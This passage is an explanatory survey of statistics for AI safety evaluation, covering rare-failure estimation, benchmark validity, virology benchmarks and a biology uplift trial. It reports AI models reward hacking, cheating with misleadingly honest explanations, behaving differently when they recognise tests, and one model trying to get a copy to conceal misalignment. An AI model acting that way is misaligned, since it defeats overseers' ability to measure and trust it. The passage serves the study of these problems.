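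To measure $q_1$, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the fault. They might train a model to have it, or use a version without safety training. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their methods find the fault in them. The number of runs on the control also matters. If a method finds the fault in nine of ten runs, its true success rate could be as low as 61% (the one-sided 95% limit). At that rate, with $q_0$ still at 10%, a clean campaign would multiply the odds of a fault by 0.44 instead of 0.11.

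The other rate, $q_0$, is harder to measure because testers first have to agree on which models are acceptable. A judge that counts harmless responses as harmful will raise it. Kaur suggests using an upper bound when nobody can estimate $q_0$, which gives a cautious value for the evidence.

A control also covers only the kind of fault its builders put in. Barnett and Thiergart argue that training can draw out hidden abilities for which humans have examples, such as known software vulnerabilities, but not abilities nobody has thought of. They also think evaluators can probably outperform amateur attackers but might not match a state. If a small team finds no failures, that is therefore better evidence about what amateurs could do than about what an intelligence agency could do.

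### Test miles for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars pose the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the formula above, self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

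Good cars could also fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car that was 20% safer would have a 9% chance. Even a car ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. Similarly, a developer that tolerates no failures in a large safety test will reject many models that meet its standard.

If the cars have some fatal crashes, the required distances are much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would show a rate no higher than the human one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release, and recommended adding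 simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the RAND figure. It drove those miles while operating as a public service, so the evidence came after release. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused death or serious injury, which Waymo counts together. Human drivers had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas, so Waymo had 95% fewer.

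This is strong evidence about serious crashes in those cities, but weaker evidence about deaths alone or about driving in snow, which is rare there. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by insurers, reports that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin, their crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample there was relatively small, which makes the estimate less precise.

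AI developers can collect trials much faster than this. The invented assistant has 275 million conversations in four weeks. But a harmful conversation is counted only if a person or program recognises it, whereas a death on the road is hard to miss. Attackers also look for ways to make an AI system fail, while few people try to make a driverless car crash.

### What breaks the limit

The $3/n$ limit applies to the kind of inputs in the test, and extending it to real use requires an assumption about how test inputs relate to real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the real queries. This shows only that the test sets do not resemble ordinary use. They may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public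 collection of real attacks to check this against.

A test with no failures limits only the rate of failures that the judge can detect. If the judge detects only half of the harmful responses, a run of 520 prompts with no detected failures limits the rate of detectable failures to 0.57% and the rate of all failures to twice that.

The prompts also have to be new to the model. Suppose a first run finds ten failures, the developer trains the model on those prompts, and a second run finds none. The rule of three no longer applies, because the developer has changed the model to pass these prompts. A fresh set of prompts from the same source would solve this. The model must also behave in the test as it does in real use, and it may not if it recognises the test. Finally, the limit applies only to the version and settings that the developer tested, so an update needs either a new test or an argument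 that the change doesn't matter.

### Searching instead of sampling

The calculations for benchmarks assume that testers wait for failures to turn up by chance. Testers can instead make failures more common on purpose and then correct for having done so, which statisticians call importance sampling. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, draw $n$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the altered version, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

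$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Suppose the original model responds harmfully to some request once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so once in 10. In the simplest case, each harmful response is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, so it counts as one thousandth of a failure. About 50 of 500 responses from the altered model would be harmful, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is (50/1,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 responses from the original model would have a 95% chance of finding no failures, which would put an upper limit of 0.6% on its failure rate, about 60 times the true rate.

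Angell and colleagues produced the altered version by adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity that pushed it towards unsafe responses. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead, and estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. They tested it on small models and on events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular words. The estimates are still rough. When each estimate used 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% fell within a factor of about 16 of the true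 probability on average. That may be good enough to tell a risk of one in a billion from one in a million.

A tester can also estimate the chance of a rare event by breaking the path to it into more common steps. If each of six steps has a 1 in 10 chance of following the one before, the tester can estimate each chance from a modest sample and multiply the six together to get 1 in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a technique like this from physics.

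Checking a rare-event method requires a reference rate, which takes many ordinary samples to establish. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) used 1,048,576 of them to estimate that 1.24 in 100,000 continuations of one story prompt were toxic. That rate rests on about 13 toxic responses, so it could be off by a quarter or more. Each rare-event method in the paper had 14,336 samples. Ordinary sampling with that many would find no toxic responses 84% of the time.

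Kaur says the most important open question about these limits is how well adaptive methods perform on rare failures. For a single fixed prompt, they now seem to perform well, since importance sampling can measure rates too low to detect with any practical number of ordinary samples. But real use involves many prompts, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the rate of harmful responses by several orders of magnitude. They report some success in predicting average and worst-case rates for requests they had not tested.

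An estimate can also be too low in a way that is hard to notice, because the sample will probably miss any kind of failure that the original model has but the altered one rarely produces. Yang and colleagues treat this as a central difficulty in designing the altered model. An outside tester who can only exchange messages with a system can't use their method or that of Angell and colleagues, because both require access to the model's internals.

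## Static benchmarks

Most benchmark results are mixed, with a model getting some items right and others wrong. If a benchmark has $n$ items and $s(x_i)$ is the credit that its scoring rule gives the model on item $x_i$, the score is the average:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x_i)$$

A static benchmark score estimates how well a model does on the benchmark's items under the test's settings. Testers can make this estimate very precise by running the same items many times, but more runs don't show how the model would do on other items. Any wider claim requires assuming that the items resemble the tasks the claim is about.

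Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 95% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones right. Its score is 65%. If 90% of real users' questions are easy, the model will answer 89% of all their questions correctly. A tester who knows the real mix can reweight the results this way, but only for kinds of question that the benchmark includes.

### Construct validity

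People usually want a benchmark to measure something more general than performance on its items, such as reasoning, honesty or safety. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score is evidence about that broader property.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences with the help of 29 experts. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the task is to solve word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. They consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but would want a clearer argument before anyone used it to measure logical reasoning. A set of 500 harmful requests needs a similar argument before its refusal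 rate can be used to measure safety.

In a review of articles about benchmarks, only 53% of the articles presented evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About 78% defined the phenomenon being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested because people disagree about what "harmlessness" means. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

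At least 27% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed include items chosen because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers picked to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which models struggle with.

A benchmark can be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is, so these figures don't mean that half of all benchmarks are invalid. The review covers only conference papers published up to 2024 and leaves out the private tests that make up much of a modern system card.

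### Capability and refusal benchmarks

Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do. A high score is evidence that the model can solve problems of the kind tested, because it has done so under the test's conditions. A low score is much weaker evidence that it can't.

Refusal benchmarks measure how often a model declines harmful requests, and other safety benchmarks measure how often its responses break a policy. The results estimate these rates for the chosen requests, and each unsafe response also shows that the model can produce one. A refusal rate means little without the compliance rate on harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both rates for Beam, a model with downloadable weights. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

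A model that saw a benchmark's questions in training will probably score too high. If the benchmark measures capability, the developer may add safeguards the model didn't need. If it measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, the error is more dangerous, because the developer may release a model that is less safe than it looks.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure whether AI models can help with practical laboratory work on viruses. Each question describes a situation in an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience, and other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could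 answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

SecureBio set a baseline by giving virologists questions in their own areas of expertise, on which they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model when SecureBio published the test, scored 43.8% on the full set and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. In December 2026, SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

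Experts answer only 22% of the questions in their own field correctly. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer represents a consensus among several virologists, which an individual often misses and models are surprisingly good at finding. If that is right, the comparison shows that GPT-6.2 Astra agrees with the consensus far more often than one virologist working alone does. A virologist who could ask colleagues might score much higher.

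Results from other tests suggest that the choice of baseline matters a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that every model OpenAI compared beat the median expert on a private set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio. In another test in the card, models must find errors that testers added to published laboratory protocols, and all of them scored below the 54% achieved by a consensus of experts. A report could therefore describe models as better or worse than experts, depending on which test it cited. The questions also differ, so the baseline may explain only part of the gap.

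The 61% score is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve difficult practical problems in virology. SecureBio also ran an updated version of the test, with answers that are harder to guess through shortcuts, and the model again scored about 61%. If it had relied heavily on those shortcuts, its score should have fallen. The three-point gain over GPT-6 Astra is less informative, since it amounts to about ten questions. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored lower than earlier models on two of SecureBio's other biology benchmarks.

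SecureBio says that VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is. The test covers standard techniques that researchers use every day, and SecureBio left out some material it considered too dangerous. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* nevertheless used early VCT results to support a much wider claim, that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". That claim follows only if amateurs can get far enough to run into the problems VCT asks about, describe them well, and carry out the advice. SecureBio replies to the first point that tutorials and the same AI models can help people get that far. That is plausible, but VCT does not test it, and laboratory trials with novices would test it more directly.

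Dangerous work could also depend on abilities that VCT doesn't test. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, cites an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist attacker looking for ideas, and concluded that the model "shows weakness" at coming up with biological threats. The exercise was small, and OpenAI has not published its details. Its result is compatible with the VCT score because troubleshooting a known method is a different skill from inventing a new threat.

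### Refused questions

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61% leaves out the questions it refused, as SecureBio's scores generally do. Let $a$ be the share of answered questions that the model gets right and $r$ the share of all questions that it refuses. The published score is $a$, but the share of all questions to which a user gets a correct answer is

$$(1-r)\,a$$

If a model that scored 61% refused 40% of the questions, users would get correct answers to about 37% of the full set. If it refused 95%, they would get correct answers to about 3%, and the published score would still be 61%. The model was also tested with its external filters switched off, so ordinary users may get even less help.

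Even as a measure of what the model knows, $a$ is biased if the refused questions are harder or easier than the rest. The share of all questions that the model could have answered correctly is between $(1-r)a$ and $(1-r)a+r$. For a refusal rate of 40%, that is between 37% and 77%. OpenAI counts every refusal as a success on one of its biology tests, so it reports the upper end of this range. On another test, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused so often that it was difficult to draw conclusions about its ability.

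Some systems hand sensitive requests to another model instead of refusing them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8 took over some tasks, and testers had to search the logs to find out which ones. The API that most testers used refused the same requests, though testers could choose to resend them to Opus 4.8. Some testers therefore measured Fable 5 alone, while others measured the whole service, including its refusals and substitutions. The first measurement is more useful for judging Fable 5's capability, and the second for judging what customers receive.

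### Elicitation budgets

UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. OpenAI notes that performance in one evaluation improved by up to 59% when UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. If that is a relative increase, a model that had completed 10 steps of an attack would complete about 16 with the larger budget. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so even the score at 100 million tokens was a lower bound on what the model could do.

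For a claim about capability, testers should use the strongest setup that a capable user could plausibly have, and report what it cost. OpenAI points out that the standard setups for comparing models can understate what a model can do when they lack a feature the model relies on. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the software around it condensed its earlier work to keep the important details available.

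The result also depends on the number of attempts. One of UK AISI's ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. If its true chance of success is 10% per attempt, there was about a 35% chance that it would fail all ten, and UK AISI might then have reported that it could not complete the range. OpenAI counts a model as passing one of its cyber scenarios if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. That is sensible for a capability claim, but a pass doesn't show that the model succeeds reliably.

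### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut the testers did not intend, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. It roughly doubled METR's initial estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a given reliability. GPT-5.4's results at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. People then reviewed its successes and found that some came from reward hacking, and counting only the other successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

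The lower figure is a better estimate of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, although it may be too low if GPT-5.4 could have solved some of those tasks without shortcuts. The shortcuts are also evidence about how the model behaves, and they might worry a developer as much as the time horizon does.

Reviewers who read only a model's explanations can mistake reward hacking for success. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. The automatic grader marked a few runs as cheating. At first these looked like grader errors because the model's explanations sounded honest, but the numbers in the explanations didn't match those in the model's code.

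### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if a model has already seen its items, or can look up the answers during the test. Bean and colleagues cite work in which models did significantly worse on new questions similar to GSM8K's than on the originals, which suggests that contamination had raised their scores. A simple model shows what such a drop might mean. If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the items and gets a share $a$ of the others right, its score is

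$$c+(1-c)\,a$$

Suppose a model scores 90% on the old questions and 80% on new ones that are equally hard. Setting $a$ to 80% gives $c=50\%$. Under these assumptions, memorising half the benchmark raises the score by only ten points, because the model would have answered most of the memorised questions correctly anyway.

Contamination can build up even if nobody leaks the questions. When many developers try to raise their scores on the same benchmark, they keep the training methods that work, including methods that help little elsewhere. Over time this has much the same effect as training on the test questions.

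Keeping the items private is the main defence. OpenAI's virology questions from SecureBio were private, and so were the protocols in another of its tests. For that test, scientists were asked to write down procedures they had used themselves and to change several steps of any that came from a publication. But outsiders can't check private items for mistakes. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping only some of the items private, so that testers can compare scores on the public and private parts.

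### Broken items and scoring rules

Some benchmark items have wrong reference answers, missing files or instructions that leave out something the scoring program requires. These flaws usually lower scores. If 10% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%. SecureBio has seen a few Virology Capabilities Test questions on which AI models consistently disagree with the experts' answers. As models overtake the experts who write such questions, it becomes harder to tell whether the models or the experts are wrong.

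Broken items can also make a model look less safe than it is. On OpenAI's difficult test conversations about hate, GPT-5.4 gave acceptable responses 94.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 86.8%, so the measured failure rate more than doubled. OpenAI found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

A scoring rule can be flawed even when every item is sound. HealthBench grades answers to medical questions against lists of points that a good answer might include, so longer answers have more chances to earn credit. OpenAI estimated the effect of length by running models at different verbosity levels, then adjusted its scores. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 had the highest score of five OpenAI models, at 64.2. Its answers were by far the longest, and the adjustment lowered its score to 50.9, the lowest of the five.

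### Test prompts and real prompts

OpenAI published two very different figures for how often GPT-5.5 gives unsafe responses involving harassment. In a test using conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly, 17.8% of responses were unsafe. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 rewrite the final response in a broad sample of real GPT-5.4 conversations, and estimated that about 0.056% of all responses would break the harassment policy.

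The first figure is about 320 times the second, but both could be right. They would agree if 1 in 320 real conversations were as difficult as those in the benchmark and GPT-5.5 never failed in the rest. The benchmark is better for finding out whether GPT-5.5 handles difficult cases, because it contains many of them. The second figure is much closer to a rate for real use, although OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The second figure also covers only the model, without the product's other safeguards.

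### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by asking it questions in a setting where high scores might lead its developers to remove an ability or block its release. The model still answered 99.6% correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it thought its alignment was being tested. That share was 0% when Apollo removed the incentive to underperform, so the incentive probably made the model suspect a test.

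The good result could mean that GPT-5.5 does not sandbag, or only that it does not sandbag when it recognises a sandbagging test. The figures slightly favour the first explanation. If each sample was one question, the wrong answers made up 0.4% of samples. Even if all of them came from the 48% of samples with no clear signs of awareness, GPT-5.5 would have answered more than 99% of those correctly. But it may still have recognised the test without writing that it had. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized".

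Anthropic ran automated tests of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour and checked whether the model internally treated them as tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

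These figures count different things, so they don't show which model is more aware:

| Result | What it counts | Where testers looked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 52% | Samples from one sandbagging test with at least moderate signs of awareness | Written reasoning |
| GPT-5.5, 22.1% | Samples from Apollo's testing overall with at least moderate signs of awareness | Written reasoning |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% | Test transcripts in which awareness seemed to affect a choice | Internal activity |

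None of them shows whether awareness made the models look safer or less safe. Let $w$ be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, $h_1$ its failure rate in those runs and $h_0$ its failure rate in the others. The test then gives a failure rate of

$$w\,h_1+(1-w)\,h_0$$

If a model recognises a share $w$ of test items as tests, it may fail on those items at a different rate, $h_1$, from its rate in real use, $h_0$. If it fails on the other items at the rate $h_0$, the measured failure rate differs from the real one by $w(h_1-h_0)$. Measuring how often the model recognises tests gives only $w$, which isn't enough to tell whether the measured rate is too low or too high. For example, when $w=40\%$ and $h_0=10\%$, the measured rate is 6.8% if $h_1=2\%$, which is too low, and 14% if $h_1=20\%$, which is too high.

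The formula also limits how far test awareness could lower the measured rate below the real one. The measured rate is at least $(1-w)h_0$, so the real rate can be at most 1.67 times the measured one when $w=40\%$, and at most 20 times when $w=95\%$. This assumes that testers detect every case of awareness and that the remaining runs are typical of real use. The second assumption is doubtful if models mainly recognise tests in the most extreme scenarios.

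The best way to find out which way recognising a test shifts a model's behaviour is to change whether the model believes it is being tested and compare the results. In one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A test that Fable 5.2 recognised could therefore make it look much more honest than it is, although peralice tried this on only one task and calls the work tentative.

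Test awareness can also make behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cyber test, and found that it frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* explains that models that detect a test may try harder to pass it, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because they see no real consequences. Its experiments changed the internal activity associated with test awareness in several open-weight models. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, from the same line of research, reports that the effect on safety differed between models, so testers would have to measure it for each new one.

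Better results could be a reason for concern. METR (2026) wrote of GPT-5.6 Sol that if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, it might become more worried that they had learned to evade detection. This makes sense if a model that had really improved would still make some mistakes in a large test, while one that had learned to hide them would show almost none. A sudden fall to zero would then be evidence of hiding. METR had specific grounds for suspicion, since the incidents OpenAI had reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

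A drop in how often a model mentions that it is being tested doesn't establish that the model is less aware of testing. When GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer such remarks, Apollo warned that the model might be less aware or that its awareness might be "less visible to evaluators", according to a statement quoted by the news site Forkast.

### Comparison and early warning

Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, which makes them good for comparing models. When two models are tested on the same items, comparing their results item by item removes much of the noise. McNemar's test does this using only the items that one model passes and the other fails. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that passes any such item.

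Suppose a new model fails 15 more items than the old one on a benchmark of 1,000. If it fails 20 items that the old model passed and passes 5 that the old model failed, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. If the numbers are 120 and 105, the scores still differ by 1.5 percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

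OpenAI used this test for GPT-5.5 Instant. The share of acceptable responses fell from 86.7% to 70.3% on prompts about gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% on sexual content. Both falls were statistically significant. The fall for hate, from 90.4% to 82.7%, was larger than the one for sexual content but was not statistically significant. The two significant falls gave OpenAI good reason to look at what had changed.

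Some flaws matter less when comparing two models, because a broken item or an unrealistic mix of prompts affects both. The comparison can still mislead if a flaw affects one model more than the other, as the translation requests did for GPT-5.5 and awareness of tests did for Fable 5.2. Small benchmarks also leave a lot of uncertainty. On UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% within five attempts, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, with a margin of about 20 points.

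Benchmarks can also give early warning, because a developer can run them on every new model, while laboratory trials are slow and expensive. Testers can run them on old models to establish a trend. SecureBio did this with VCT and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro could already outscore the median virologist in February 2024, more than a year before the test was available.

A warning is more useful if the developer has decided in advance what will count as one. OpenAI decided that a 30% jump in its biochemistry score from one model to the next would call for further investigation. GPT-5.4 scored 31.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%, so the increase was too small to call for one. OpenAI had no threshold for a newer test of how much simulated laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself, so it is harder to say what should follow from any result.

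A benchmark stops giving early warning when the best models solve nearly all of it. OpenAI replaced some of its standard safety tests for this reason, and GPT-5.5 did so well on OpenAI's professional hacking challenges that the company did not run them on the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were no longer hard enough to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on the trend across earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

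## Controlled uplift trials

Uplift trials measure whether people achieve more when they have the model, which high benchmark scores do not establish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory.

### What random assignment establishes

If people choose whether to use AI, those who use it may do better for unrelated reasons. Hong and colleagues found that participants with higher scores on a non-verbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells. If those participants had also been more inclined to use AI, it would have appeared to help even if it had no effect.

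Random assignment solves this problem. Let $Y_i(1)$ be 1 if person $i$ would succeed with access to AI and 0 if not, and let $Y_i(0)$ be the same for that person without access. The average effect of access on $N$ participants is

$$\tau=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\right]$$

Researchers can observe each person under only one condition, so they can't calculate $\tau$ directly. But if chance alone decides who gets access, the two groups will tend to have similar ability, experience and motivation, and the remaining differences shrink as the groups grow. The difference between the groups' success rates is then an unbiased estimate of $\tau$, and a confidence interval shows how far off that estimate could plausibly be due to chance.

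A controlled uplift trial estimates only how much access to the tested models changed the participants' average result on the chosen task, compared with the chosen baseline.

The main analysis in the trial by Hong and colleagues estimates the effect of having access to AI, which is different from the effect of using it. Two of the 77 people with access left within 48 hours without using it, and four of the 76 without access reported using AI occasionally. The analysis keeps all of them in their original groups, because moving or dropping them would bring back self-selection.

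An average can also hide large differences between people. An average effect of zero might mean that access made no difference to anyone, or that it helped some people and misled just as many. The second possibility is much worse if the worry is about a few dangerous individuals.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

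Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. The tasks used low-risk materials to model parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. Because of this, when the researchers later lowered the success threshold for one task, they could not have known which group the change would favour.

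The preregistered primary outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded in all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | One-sided P |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.759 |
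| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 |
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.329 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 |

The P value of 0.759 comes from a one-sided test of whether access raised the completion rate. If access made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. This does not mean there is a 76% chance that AI has no effect.

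The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the evidence is strongest for growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded and 63% of the internet group did (P = 0.025). That result alone is not very convincing, because the researchers tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which gives up to a 19% chance of at least one false positive. People who keep attending may also differ between the groups. But the AI group as a whole also succeeded about six days sooner on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days), so AI probably helped with this task.

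Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, to learn more from the small number of successes. They assumed that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, and they allowed for differences in participants' skill. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that access helps at all.

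For completing all three core tasks, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model also uses results from the tasks where the AI group did better. That is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but less so if assembling DNA is a real exception. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one registered beforehand.

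Another analysis looked at how far people got. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. The probability that AI access helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The eight-week trial was too short to show whether people with more time would turn that progress into success.

### What the null result excludes

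The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If the success rate is $p_0$ without AI and $p_1$ with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. With $p_0=6.6\%$ and 76 people per group, solving for $p_1$ gives about 22%. The one-sided exact test that Hong and colleagues used gives nearly the same answer. The trial therefore had at least a four in five chance of detecting an effect only if AI more than tripled the completion rate. Detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would take about 320 people per group, more than four times the number who took part.

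The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. They assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, so that 75 people per group would give 90% power. Outside forecasters also overestimated success. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 17 virology experts, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

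Before a trial runs, power describes what effect it can be expected to detect. Afterward, the confidence interval is a better guide to the size of the effect, and here its upper limit is a gain of 6.9 percentage points. The result is therefore strong evidence against a rise to 22%. If the true rate with AI had been 22%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 1 in 20,000. The result also counts heavily against the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected.

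The trial does not rule out a gain of less than 6.9 percentage points, which could still matter. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Even a ratio of 2.62 would mean a gain of under 6.9 points if the true rate without AI is below about 4%, which is quite possible when only five people succeeded.

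A failure to find a significant difference is not evidence that the difference is small. To test whether it is small, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers state in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the true effect is smaller than that. Hong and colleagues' data would have supported the claim that AI made no important difference if they had set this threshold at 10 percentage points, but not if they had set it at 3.

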